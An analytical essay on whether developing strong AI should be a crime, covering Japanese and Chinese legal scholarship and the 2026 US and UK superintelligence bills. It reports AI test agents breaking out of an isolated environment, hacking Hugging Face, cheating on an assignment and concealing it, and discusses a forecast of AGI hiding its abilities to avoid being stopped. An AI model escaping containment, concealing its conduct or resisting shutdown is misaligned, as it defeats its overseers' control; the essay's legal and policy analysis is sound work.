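# Whether Developing Strong Artificial Intelligence Should Be a Crime

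## What the proposed offence is and what a criminal offence must contain

Some criminal-law scholars propose making it a crime to develop strong artificial intelligence, which roughly means an AI system with general ability at or above the human level that can set and pursue its own goals. The broadest version of the offence would cover anyone who researches, supports or applies such a system, including the engineers who train it, the backers who supply money or computers, and the firms that use it. The defendants would be people, and prosecutors could charge them before the system had hurt anybody.

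Osamu Magata's *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law* (2021) calls for new criminal provisions against particular kinds of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for strong AI. The article is a research programme more than a draft statute, and it leaves open which research to punish, from what stage and how heavily. In 2026 the idea of a ban spread from law journals to legislatures. The law firm Pinsent Masons has described moves against "superintelligent" AI in Britain and the United States.

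Two other debates use much of the same vocabulary. One is about whether an AI system can itself be a criminal. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models. In the first, the system is the innocent instrument of a human offender. In the second, its programmer or user is liable for an offence that was the natural and probable consequence of using it. In the third, the system itself is guilty. The third model is easiest to imagine for offences that need no guilty mind, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) gives the example of a driverless car that breaks the speed limit.

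Lawyers still disagree about whether to punish AI itself. Liu Xianquan (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, an article on how criminal responsibility changes with AI, proposes punishing a strong AI by deleting its data, rewriting its program or, as the equivalent of execution, erasing the program altogether. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe, consider today's AI systems unsuitable for punishment because they cannot understand retribution. Liu Renwen, in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a symposium paper on AI and criminal risk, asks those who would punish a strong AI whether humans could still destroy it once it had escaped their control. This doubt is also a reason to examine the conduct of its makers earlier, before control is lost.

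Someone can deny that AI can be criminally responsible and still want to restrain the people who would build it. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Fit Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), argues that it is not a fit subject now and will not be in the future, but accepts that some areas of AI are off limits, just as scientists may clone sheep but not people. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, an article on compliance and AI crime, likewise wants courts to judge developers' conduct rather than the behaviour of their systems.

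The other debate is about accidents. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and lawyers have argued ever since about how to divide the blame for such deaths between designer, manufacturer and user. On Liu Xianquan's fairly conventional view, a designer who builds a robot for crime is guilty of an intentional offence, a careless designer or user is guilty of negligence, and nobody is guilty if the limits of the technology made the harm unforeseeable. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez think foreseeability fails as a test here, because a person who deploys a learning system can foresee that it may go wrong but not how. Excusing everyone for that reason would leave nobody answerable for the harm, while excusing no one would expose everybody involved to something close to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. They suggest that states might confine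 criminal liability to people who fell short of the state of the art or took no reasonable measures against the risk. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025) gathers governments' answers to the question, which remains open in many countries.

The proposed offence would make strong AI itself unlawful, however carefully its makers worked, whereas a driverless car is a lawful product and any offence lies in making or using it badly. Some reforms come closer to the strong-AI offence. The SAL Law Reform Committee's *Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems*, a guide from Singapore, mentions two possible offences for developers or operators who create a risk, but these would punish negligence rather than work on a particular kind of system.

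### The parts of an offence

In many countries, a man who keeps blasting explosive in his garage without a licence commits a crime, even if nothing has gone off and he had no plan to hurt anyone. That crime has the elements that an offence of developing strong AI would need.

| Part | Explosives without a licence | Strong AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected interest (the good that the offence exists to protect) | The lives and property of people nearby | In Magata's version, the "autonomous existence of humankind" |
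| Forbidden act | Keeping the material without a licence | Researching, supporting or applying, or some narrower list |
| Forbidden object | A substance that a chemist can identify | A system with general, human-level ability that directs itself |
| Fault element (what the accused intended, knew, risked or overlooked) | Knowing what the crate holds | Open: the choice runs from full intent down to carelessness |
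| Penalty | A fine or prison | Open |

English-speaking readers may be least familiar with the protected interest, which is the good that a crime injures or threatens. In the German tradition of criminal law, on which Japanese scholars draw heavily, a legislature has to name this good before it can justify punishing anyone. Magata concedes that existing law protects nothing equivalent to the autonomous existence of humankind, and leaves open whether such a broad interest is acceptable or needs to be made more concrete. The forbidden act can also be a failure to act where the law imposes a duty, as in Magata's examples of carrying on AGI research without building in an appropriate safety system.

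*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that, in judging fault, criminal courts look mainly at the defendant's own state of mind, whereas courts in civil injury cases mostly apply an objective standard. Fault has several grades. The clearest is wanting the harm, and the next is acting without wanting the harm but foreseeing it as virtually certain. Continental systems add *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and is indifferent to it. Negligence is a lower grade, and strict liability requires no fault.

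The man with the crate is at fault if he knew he had explosives, even if he did not foresee an explosion. A legislature could define the strong-AI offence in the same way, so that the prosecutor must prove what the researcher knew about the system but not what the researcher believed about the risk of catastrophe. That would make convictions easier, but it would also imprison people who sincerely believed their work was safe.

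According to Magata, retribution supports a light sentence because the danger is abstract and the chance that any one act causes harm may be small, but prevention supports a heavy one because of what is at stake.

### Crimes without harm

Most well-known crimes are harm offences, which Magata calls result crimes. They require that the harm has occurred, as murder requires a death. Magata observes that such an offence would be useless against the end of human independence, because once that result had occurred, a court would have nobody left to protect.

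The law of attempts covers some conduct before any harm occurs. A man who lights a fuse to kill someone has attempted murder even if the fuse fizzles out. But in Magata's account, an attempt requires conduct that has already created a specific risk to the protected interest, and with a system that might escape control as soon as it works, that risk arises late. Preparation offences apply earlier, for instance when someone buys poison in order to kill. To establish the fault element, however, the prosecutor must prove an intention to bring about the result, and AI researchers do not intend to destroy or enslave humankind. Magata argues that many lack even *dolus eventualis*, because they don't expect a disaster and are not indifferent to one.

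The remaining type is the endangerment offence, which is complete once a danger exists, whether or not harm follows. Magata mentions it only in a footnote, though the proposal seems to fit this category best. Lawyers divide endangerment offences into concrete and abstract ones. For a concrete offence, the prosecutor must prove that somebody was in danger on the occasion in question, as when a driver forces another car off the road. For an abstract offence, the prosecutor need only prove the conduct, because the legislature has judged that type of conduct dangerous in general. Drunk driving on an empty road is the usual example, and the crate in the garage is another.

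A strong-AI offence would have to be an abstract endangerment offence, and here the comparison with explosives weakens. Liu Xianquan distinguishes harm, which has already happened, from danger, which is a high possibility of harm, and risk, which is a general possibility of harm. Legislators treat explosives as a danger because people have seen many explosions. There is no comparable record for strong AI, so on Liu's scale research towards it would count as a risk, at least in its early stages. Under the proposal, criminal law would therefore intervene one step earlier than it does for explosives.

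Magata replies that environmental criminal law already punishes early. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly compares AI agents that escape their developers' safeguards to chemicals that leak into waterways, for which British law imposes strict liability. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a laboratory can measure how poisonous a chemical is before any of it leaks, and that knowledge makes early punishment of the polluter look fair.

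### Last resort and certainty

Two principles limit how a legislature may define these parts. The first, the last-resort principle, is that it should use criminal law only where milder law fails. Liu Renwen accepts this principle but warns against reading it as "the less criminal law the better". Its purpose is to stop the state from overusing its power to punish, and legislators may properly extend criminal law where a real danger calls for it.

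The law on explosives uses licensing as the milder measure and backs it with a criminal offence. Magata argues that AI needs criminal law because the existing guidelines are not binding and competing researchers will carry on regardless. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary guidelines, but it does not by itself justify prison, because there are many legal measures between the two. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes that developers of AGI obtain a national authority's approval of their safety and security plan in advance. A defender of the offence has to explain why such a licence, backed by fines, would fail.

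The certainty requirement means that a criminal statute must state clearly enough beforehand what it forbids. It belongs to the principle of legality, which Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez trace to Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which no one may be guilty of an offence for conduct that was not criminal at the time. A hopelessly vague crime has a similar defect to a retroactive one because it gives people very little warning. The drafter of an explosives offence can attach a list of substances, but Magata faces two problems. First, regulation has to begin before human-level AI exists, but that period has no natural starting point and could include any piece of computer science. Second, if the crime is working without an "appropriate" safety system, researchers need to know what counts as appropriate, and experts disagree about that.

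### Strong AI and independent control ability

The certainty requirement applies mainly to the definition of what is forbidden, and the terms in this field are used inconsistently. Ye cites one scholar who counted thirteen definitions of artificial intelligence. "Strong AI" goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the view that a computer running the right program would really think. Ye's definition partly follows Searle's. In it, weak AI solves problems in a particular field and has no consciousness or will, while strong AI can do everything that humans do, is aware of itself and its surroundings, and can adjust its tasks. Some writers add a further class for systems far beyond the cleverest human minds, usually called superintelligence in English, although the bills of 2026 use that word more broadly.

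Engineers tend to leave philosophy out of their definitions. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021), a paper on technical safeguards, treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing. *Keep the Future Human* breaks AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and applies the term only to a system that is strong in all three. It counts AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence, but AlphaFold is not general. This is a better starting point for a statute than Searle's definition, because a court can at least hear evidence about what a system does.

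Ye wrote in 2019 that research towards strong AI had not taken even its first step and that the goal was unattainable in principle. That is hard to maintain in December 2026, at least as a claim about ability. The leading public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, carry out long tasks as agents, alone or in teams. They write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and their methods for aligning and monitoring all these models are imperfect. Whether any of these systems is already strong AI depends on the definition.

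The scholars worry about a system that is no longer under anyone's control, which definitions based on ability alone would miss. They therefore borrow from the law on human defendants, which holds a person criminally responsible only if they have the capacities of recognition and control. Liu Xianquan defines recognition as the ability to understand the nature, consequences and effect of one's conduct, and control as the ability to decide whether to carry it out. Courts excuse small children and some people with severe mental illness because they lack one or both. Liu applies the same two capacities to machines. A weak system may recognise and control a great deal, but only within the program that people gave it, while a strong system does so independently of them. Independent control ability is therefore a system's capacity to direct its own behaviour outside what its makers programmed or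 permit.

Courts use the test to decide whether a human defendant deserves blame, but an offence against makers would use it to define what they may not make, without blaming the machine. This makes several objections to Liu much weaker. Liu Renwen objects that animals can also recognise and control in some sense, and that the legal test refers to an ability to understand social norms. That is a reason not to prosecute an AI system, but a system can be dangerous without understanding any norms. Ye objects that a machine's capacity for control will always be zero because it has no consciousness and therefore no will, and points out that a driverless car does not move until a person starts it. But a system that evades its makers' instructions is out of their control whether or not it is conscious of doing so.

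The borrowed test must still separate independence from malfunction. In the Tesla crash that Liu Renwen recounts, the car's software mistook the bright side of a trailer for sky. The makers had not intended this, but the car was not acting independently. The phrase "outside the program" also helps little with modern systems, which learn their behaviour from data, so nobody can fully predict what they will do, as Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez note. Liu Xianquan rates an ATM as 10 to 30 per cent "human", a weak AI as 50 to 70 and a strong one as 90 or more, but the article gives no way of measuring these percentages. "Outside what the makers permit" is more workable, because a court can compare instructions with behaviour. On a literal reading, however, a developer who permitted the system to do anything would have built nothing forbidden.

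## The case made by criminal-law scholars in China and Japan, and their critics

Criminal law has the hardest time reaching a researcher who builds a dangerous system carefully and with good intentions. In Japan, Magata proposes a new offence to cover such researchers. Chinese criminal lawyers began writing about strong AI at about the same time, but Ye noted in 2019 that they mainly discussed whether the machine could be an offender. Some Chinese proposals do address the makers, through either a ban without criminal penalties or duties attached to particular products.

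### Magata's argument for a new offence

Magata begins by forecasting that AI will keep improving until somebody produces a human-level AGI. The system would then try to preserve itself and pursue its own purposes, hiding its growing abilities so that people would not stop it. While they thought it harmless, it would very quickly improve itself into a superintelligence that nobody could control. If human prosperity were not among its purposes, it would destroy or enslave humankind. Much of this forecast comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

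Magata claims only that events could take this course, and argues that the happy future AI enthusiasts expect is also just a possibility, with no better scientific support. In Magata's view, letting research run freely is therefore a bet that would be disastrous for humankind to lose. Magata adds that half of the experts in one survey expected human-level AI by 2040, and that a quarter of engineers are pessimistic about what would follow. The sources for the second figure are a series of interviews from 2011 and an article from 2015, which show that some engineers worry but are poor evidence of the odds. The argument needs only a chance of disaster too large to ignore, so it depends much less on these figures than on the order of events.

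Harm and preparation offences do not cover well-meaning researchers, who have hurt nobody and intend no disaster. In Magata's forecast, the law of attempts would apply too late. The risk becomes specific enough for an attempt at about the time the system overtakes its makers and hides the fact, so by the time prosecutors had evidence of an attempt, arresting the staff would no longer help.

Liu Renwen would not punish diligent developers whose system changed itself by learning and injured people in a way they could not have foreseen, because people should answer only for their own blameworthy acts. Existing law therefore provides no grounds for punishing a careful researcher before a disaster, because no harm has occurred, or afterwards, because the researcher was not at fault.

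Magata wants the new law to apply before anyone builds human-level AI. After that point, in what Magata calls the stage of "difficulty in control", the gap in ability between people and machines would grow exponentially. This timing is right only if the steps after human-level AI are fast or hidden. If a human-level system took decades to become superintelligent and misbehaved visibly on the way, legislators could wait for a real example and then ban whatever had produced it. Magata finished the article in October 2020, and the period before human-level AI may now be nearly over.

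### A crime of leaving something out

Magata does not want to punish all AGI research that poses a threat, because this would restrict scientific freedom too much. The article's examples of crimes are failures to act, in which a developer carries on AGI research without an appropriate program to prevent hostile behaviour towards humans or an appropriate safety system to keep the AGI under control. Magata lists the two separately because an AGI that was merely indifferent to people could also be dangerous if they lost control of it.

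Lawyers call this a genuine omission offence (in German, *echtes Unterlassungsdelikt*), meaning that the failure to act is the whole crime. In Germany, someone who walks past an accident victim without helping may be guilty of such an offence, whether or not the victim recovers. This form suits Magata's purpose well because a prosecutor would have to prove only that the laboratory was doing research of the regulated kind and had left out the required program. The prosecutor would not have to prove harm, a specific risk or a wish for disaster, the points on which the existing offences fail.

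It also makes the offence narrower than a ban on researching, supporting or applying strong AI, because a laboratory that installed an adequate safety system could lawfully go on to build an AGI. How much narrower depends on whether anyone knows how to make one. Criminal law normally punishes an omission only if the person could have done what the law required. If no known program would keep an AGI safe, a laboratory could comply only by giving up the research, and the omission offence would amount to a ban. The meaning of "appropriate" therefore affects both how clear the law is and how much research it would stop.

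Liu Yuqing and other Chinese engineers trace the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They propose that during research, developers check the theoretical foundations, make models interpretable, strictly limit the system's basic values and agree on technical standards. Most of these are still research aims that developers cannot yet implement, though a court could compare a laboratory's work with a technical standard. But if an AGI could hide its abilities from its makers, as forecast, it might also pass the tests in its own safety program.

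The most practical proposal is in a footnote by Magata, who suggests a duty to report certain AGI research, with punishment for those who do not. Magata's concern is that researchers who dislike the rules might work in secret, which would itself be dangerous. Researchers willing to hide a project would presumably break this rule too, but a prosecutor could then convict them for failing to report it, without proving what their system could do or whether its safeguards were good enough. The law would still have to define the research that people must report.

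None of this would work in one country alone, because development that was illegal in Japan could continue elsewhere. Magata accepts this and wants the rules to apply worldwide, but in the article calls only for international research on how to govern AGI.

### Chinese proposals aimed at makers

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for "next-generation" AI, in which it called for rapid development and for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. Legal scholars then wrote much more about AI, and some tried to identify what nobody should be allowed to make.

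In *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Security Risks and Lawful Prevention and Control of AI Application"), Zhang Min, a professor of commercial law, and Li Qian (2018) start from the premise that law should guard against even a minor source of danger or an unlikely disaster. They sort AI applications into three groups. The first covers anything the law does not list, which companies may develop freely. The second is restricted and includes artificial emotion and self-awareness, which companies need official approval to develop. The third is prohibited and includes autonomous weapons and brain-like technology that might destroy or overthrow humanity.

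For the brain-like technology, however, Zhang and Li would forbid only production and application. Research could continue, as it does with cloning, which doctors may use to grow organs but not to make people. This division does not fit Magata's forecast, in which a system able to outwit its makers becomes dangerous in the laboratory, before any company sells it. Zhang and Li also propose no crime or sentence, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored their prohibition.

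Zhang and Li write that a machine with a concept of "I" would regard humans as alien and threaten their survival. They mention scholars who would ban the technology outright for that reason, but they would only restrict it, because companions with feelings could help lonely people and autistic children. This position is odd, since few people would accept that risk for those benefits if they took the threat to survival literally. Perhaps Zhang and Li thought the threat was remote, since they classed all the AI of 2018 as weak.

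Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Self-Driving Cars"), proposes an offence closer to Magata's, though for an ordinary product. Pi argues that existing Chinese crimes fit badly when a car causes an accident under its own control, because the car is not an offender and the law should not expect too much of the person in the driver's seat. Pi would therefore make producers responsible for safety both while they build the cars and while the cars are in use. Producers who refused to carry out their safety duties during use would commit a crime if the circumstances were serious.

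Like Magata, Pi would punish a failure to act, but a car producer can learn from accidents what safety requires and can recall cars that turn out to be dangerous. Magata's researcher has to meet the duty before anyone has seen an AGI fail, and may not get a second attempt.

Pang and Olkhovik (2022), in *Criminal Liability for Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of Russian and Chinese law, discuss a small example of the same problem, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Users taught Tay to make racist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down the next day. Pang and Olkhovik ask whether creators who failed to build in a way to stop such behaviour could be guilty of negligence. More generally, they propose what they call relatively strict liability for engineers and designers whose machine partly takes over a person's ability to recognise or decide. They favour it because nobody can fully explain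 how an opaque model reached a decision, which makes fault almost impossible to prove.

Pang and Olkhovik's scheme for dividing liability is harsher on makers than Magata's offence in one respect, because it weakens the requirement of fault. It is also less ambitious, since it is meant for accidents and misuse and would not forbid anyone to build a strong AI.

### Punishing or disabling the machine

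Liu Xianquan divides the history of the technology into ordinary robots in the past, weak AI now and strong AI in the future, and would let courts convict a strong AI system itself. According to Liu Renwen, scholars who share this view would recognise a robot that can learn independently as a "third kind of person" and give it criminal responsibility. They justify this as prevention, because a machine that escaped human control might do catastrophic damage.

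Magata shares this fear, but would act against researchers before such a machine exists. Liu Xianquan's method would do little at that stage, because there is nobody to convict until the machine commits a crime.

In one argument, Liu Xianquan compares robots with companies. Courts convict companies even though they are not alive, so life cannot be a condition of criminal responsibility. Liu Renwen answers that human members form a company's will and carry it out, whereas a robot's supposed will would have formed without them. The company also keeps the profits of its crime, and civil law had recognised it as a legal person before criminal law did. The point about human members seems the strongest, because convicting a company still directs attention to the people who ran it, while convicting a robot could let its makers avoid responsibility.

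Other critics doubt that the proposed penalties would actually punish a robot. Zhou Mingchuan, whom Liu Renwen cites, points out that deleting a robot's data causes it no suffering and deprives it of no right. Any loss falls on the owner, whose property the state has damaged. Liu's comparison with animals comes from Pi Yong's 2018 article on AI and criminal justice, which concluded that criminal law should exclude both animals and non-human creations.

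Liu Renwen also asks those who would correct an offending robot's program why, if the correction works, the designers did not write the program that way at the start or make the robot shut itself down when it hurt someone. Magata's offence, which would punish designers for leaving out such safeguards, rests on a very similar idea. Liu Renwen does not conclude that designers should be punished, and instead proposes a measure against the machine.

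Liu Renwen's proposal is modelled on what continental lawyers call a security measure, an order that a court makes because a person or thing is dangerous, without having to blame anybody. Confiscating a dangerous object is one example. Under the proposal, the judicial authorities could act against a particular AI system once there was evidence that it had seriously harmed people while running autonomously and would continue to do so. They would hear technical experts and then remove the danger by technical means. They could do this without deciding whether a machine can deserve punishment or waiting for a court to find which human was at fault.

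This is sensible for a car or a factory robot but works less well for strong AI, because the authorities would have to wait for serious harm and would need a system that they could still switch off. Liu Renwen's own doubt about destroying an escaped AI applies equally to disabling it by court order. Another scholar, Huang Yunbo, would allow technical measures as soon as a danger exists. The authorities would then not have to wait for serious harm, but they would still need to be able to switch the system off.

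Security measures also do not cover the makers' own liability. Liu Renwen would apply the usual rules on intention and negligence to designers and to people who neglect their duty to supervise. In one example, an AI surgeon develops a mechanical fault during a hip replacement. The doctor in charge, who was not watching, fails to step in, and the patient needs a second operation. The doctor is guilty of negligence because proper supervision would have prevented this.

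Liu Renwen's principle of blame rules out punishing the diligent designer of a system that nobody could predict. This is a serious objection to punishing researchers for a catastrophe they did not foresee. It has less force against Magata's offence, which would punish them for ignoring a known duty, whatever happened later. But the objection applies again if the duty is impossible to perform, because a researcher who used the best safeguards available would have a good claim to be blameless.

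### The charge of false problems

Some Chinese scholars think this whole discussion is a mistake. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research"), accepts that lawyers have to design rules for new technology, but objects that many publications simply attach "AI" to a branch of law. Liu thinks these scholars invent false problems, or mistake questions about applying existing law for fundamental ones, and abandon legal doctrine for policy advice. Yu Chong, who wants criminal law to address data and algorithms, similarly criticizes a "science-fiction criminal law" preoccupied with whether robots can be legal subjects.

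Pang and Olkhovik retell a story from Austria in which a robot vacuum cleaner burned down a house in 2013, and they attribute its "suicide" to unbearably hard housework. They also list, as the first case of "robot abuse" in China, an incident at a Shenzhen technology fair in 2016 in which a robot broke the glass of a booth and injured a visitor. Zhang and Li describe the same incident as a safety risk of AI, but they cite in their notes a news report in which the fair's organisers blamed an employee for operating the robot wrongly.

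Liu Renwen replies that the risk is a real problem, and offers better evidence:

- In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany seized a technician and crushed him against a metal plate.
- In the same year a Chinese platform used AI to defeat the image tests by which websites keep out automated visitors, and so obtained people's personal data illegally.
- The Tesla and Uber crashes involved cars that were driving themselves.

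These cases show that AI can injure people and help criminals. They are much weaker evidence about strong AI, because none of the machines chose its own course of action. Pang and Olkhovik say that the existing crime of illegally obtaining citizens' personal information was enough to deal with the Chinese data case. Liu Renwen also accepts that existing doctrine can mostly handle systems with low autonomy. The two sides therefore disagree less about present-day AI than the language of true and false problems suggests.

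The scholars disagree about what lawyers should do before stronger systems arrive. Liu Renwen argues that legal doctrine and new legislation develop together. He says that where doctrine has no answer, scholars should help legislators write new rules, even if critics dismiss the result as policy advice. This is a good defence of Magata, who openly proposes legislation and is willing to look beyond conventional criminal-law theory, but it does not show that the particular rules are good.

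Liu Yanhong's more specific objections do not apply to Magata's argument. According to Liu Renwen, they include the objections that robots cannot feel the suffering that prison and execution cause people, and that punishing robots would breach the last-resort principle. The first is irrelevant to an offence committed by humans, because a researcher would suffer in prison. The accusation that scholars frighten themselves with other people's publicity is harder to dismiss, since Magata's forecast comes largely from books about the future of AI. A defender has to show that the forecast is plausible, and the use of robots in factories is not evidence of that.

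### Mind and ability

Ye's 2019 objection is more fundamental, because Ye denies that an AI with a human mind is possible. Ye argues that if intelligence includes a conscious mind as well as algorithms, nobody can build a strong AI, and scholars who would hold one responsible are discussing something that will never exist. The argument's claims about cognition, consciousness and emotion need different kinds of evidence.

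On cognition, Ye held that AI could perform very well within a single field but faced an insurmountable technical bottleneck in working across fields. This reasonably described the systems that impressed people at the time, such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017 but could only play Go. Zhang and Li likewise wrote in 2018 that weak AI, the only kind in use, could not reason or really solve problems. The general-purpose models of 2026 have disproved both claims, so the barrier between fields no longer supports the view that strong AI is impossible.

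Ye argues that consciousness can neither arise inside an AI by itself nor enter from outside, so an AI cannot have free will. Ye also argues that an AI could not feel emotions such as enjoyment of a crime or suffering from a punishment. AI progress since 2019 does not refute either claim, because a machine can prove a theorem whether or not it has experiences. But some of the supporting arguments are weak. Zhou Mingchuan, for example, holds that people cannot imitate consciousness until they thoroughly understand how it arises, yet people who lack that understanding cannot easily rule out producing consciousness by accident.

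Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* ("The Negation of the 'Subjectivity' of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law"), makes a related case from cognitive science. Zhen ranks cognition in five levels, from nerves and basic psychology through language to thought and culture, and finds that AI only simulates the lowest levels. Zhen also uses the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Zhen argues that an AI may identify an object through sensors but does not grasp the social meaning of what it does with that object. Zhen concludes that criminal-law theory need not overreact to strong AI now or in the foreseeable future.

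Zhen's view of control matters more for an offence that targets makers. Zhen argues that an AI's apparent control is only the execution of algorithms and therefore remains human control. But people can write a program without being able to control what it does. Someone who writes a computer virus chooses every instruction in it and may still be unable to stop it spreading. So even if Zhen is right that machines understand nothing, their makers may be unable to restrain them.

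The objection that machines lack minds is therefore strong against Liu Xianquan but much weaker against Magata. Magata invites confusion by writing that an AGI would have demands "like humans" and that the world would follow the will of a superintelligence, but the forecast requires a system that pursues a goal, resists interruption and conceals what it can do, not one with human feelings. Researchers can test for this behaviour without first settling whether the system is conscious.

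## Bills in the United States and Britain in 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain. Both bills avoid the question of machine minds by defining the forbidden system by what it can do, and both would let courts imprison people for building it. Neither has become law, but they specify much of what Magata left open, including the forbidden acts, the fault element and the sentence.

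### The incidents behind the bills

Supporters in both countries point to the same events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than a thousand AI agents were involved, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They were trying to get the answers to an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

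Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that left the models with internet access, not to a deliberate escape. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a similar case at Meta, in which a model hacked another company after a configuration mistake connected it to the internet.

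The OpenAI case is the best evidence for a ban, because the agents acted outside what their makers permitted and concealed it, which is close to what the scholars mean by independent control ability. In the other two cases people had left access open, though the models still broke into strangers' computers. All three cases also support a milder measure than a ban, which is better supervision. A company that takes two weeks to notice an escape is supervising badly, and improving that might be enough unless nobody can switch off the next system.

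Sanders's office also notes that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Like Magata's complaint about guidelines, this argument supports binding law of some kind, and the American bill contains several kinds.

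### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

News reports disagree about the American bill's introduction date because its sponsors presented it twice. On 3 September they announced "forthcoming" legislation, without the full text. MeriTalk mistakenly gives that as the date of introduction. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

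Sanders and Casar changed their definition of "artificial superintelligence" during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early that month, applied the term to a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Strong AI at the human level would have met the earlier performance test but not the later one. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

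The ban is permanent and covers more than developing the technology. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) also lists possessing, funding and deploying it, even inside the developer's own company. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing it. Together, these prohibitions come close to the broadest version of the scholars' offence.

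The same prohibition applies to any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. In their September press release, the sponsors said existing models can do both. Del Schlangen concludes in Reason that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories have already built.

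Schlangen seems to be right about the bill's effect, but that effect may be deliberate. Casar said on introducing the bill that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. The title is therefore a poor guide to the bill's contents. A laboratory's lawyers would have to start with the models it is running now, although a voter who hears of a ban on superintelligence will probably think of a future machine.

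#### The pause and the new department

The ban would come with a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard, the House bill generally defines a system as "advanced" if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the government would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model), and companies could not deploy those they had not yet released.

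The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a president and Congress set up the department. An administration that opposed the law would have to choose between setting up the department and prolonging the pause.

Once the department was running, companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them. Its officials would monitor systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. They could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The bill combines licensing for advanced AI with an outright ban on superintelligence and its precursors. An opponent of prison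 sentences could accept most of the licensing system and reject the ban.

#### Penalties

Certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected with a company, could face up to 20 years in prison if they violate the law recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, which suggests that many ordinary engineers would risk their careers but not prison.

A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would require it to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. It could also lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

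These penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the pause and the bans. The law of attempts ordinarily applies to people who meant to commit a crime and went beyond preparing for it. Possessing a forbidden system is already a crime even if it causes no harm, so punishing attempts extends liability to conduct still further from harm. Someone who tried and failed to build a system with a precursor trait could be guilty, although success would only have produced something that "could lead to" the real danger.

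Sanders and Casar justify the 20-year penalty by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits reckless defendants less well, because people rarely build a nuclear weapon by accident, while a laboratory might discover a precursor trait only after training a model.

The last part would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere.

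#### Support, opposition and what may come next

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support carries some weight because the bill might stop their own work, but they chose to speak up, so their views don't show what most of their colleagues think.

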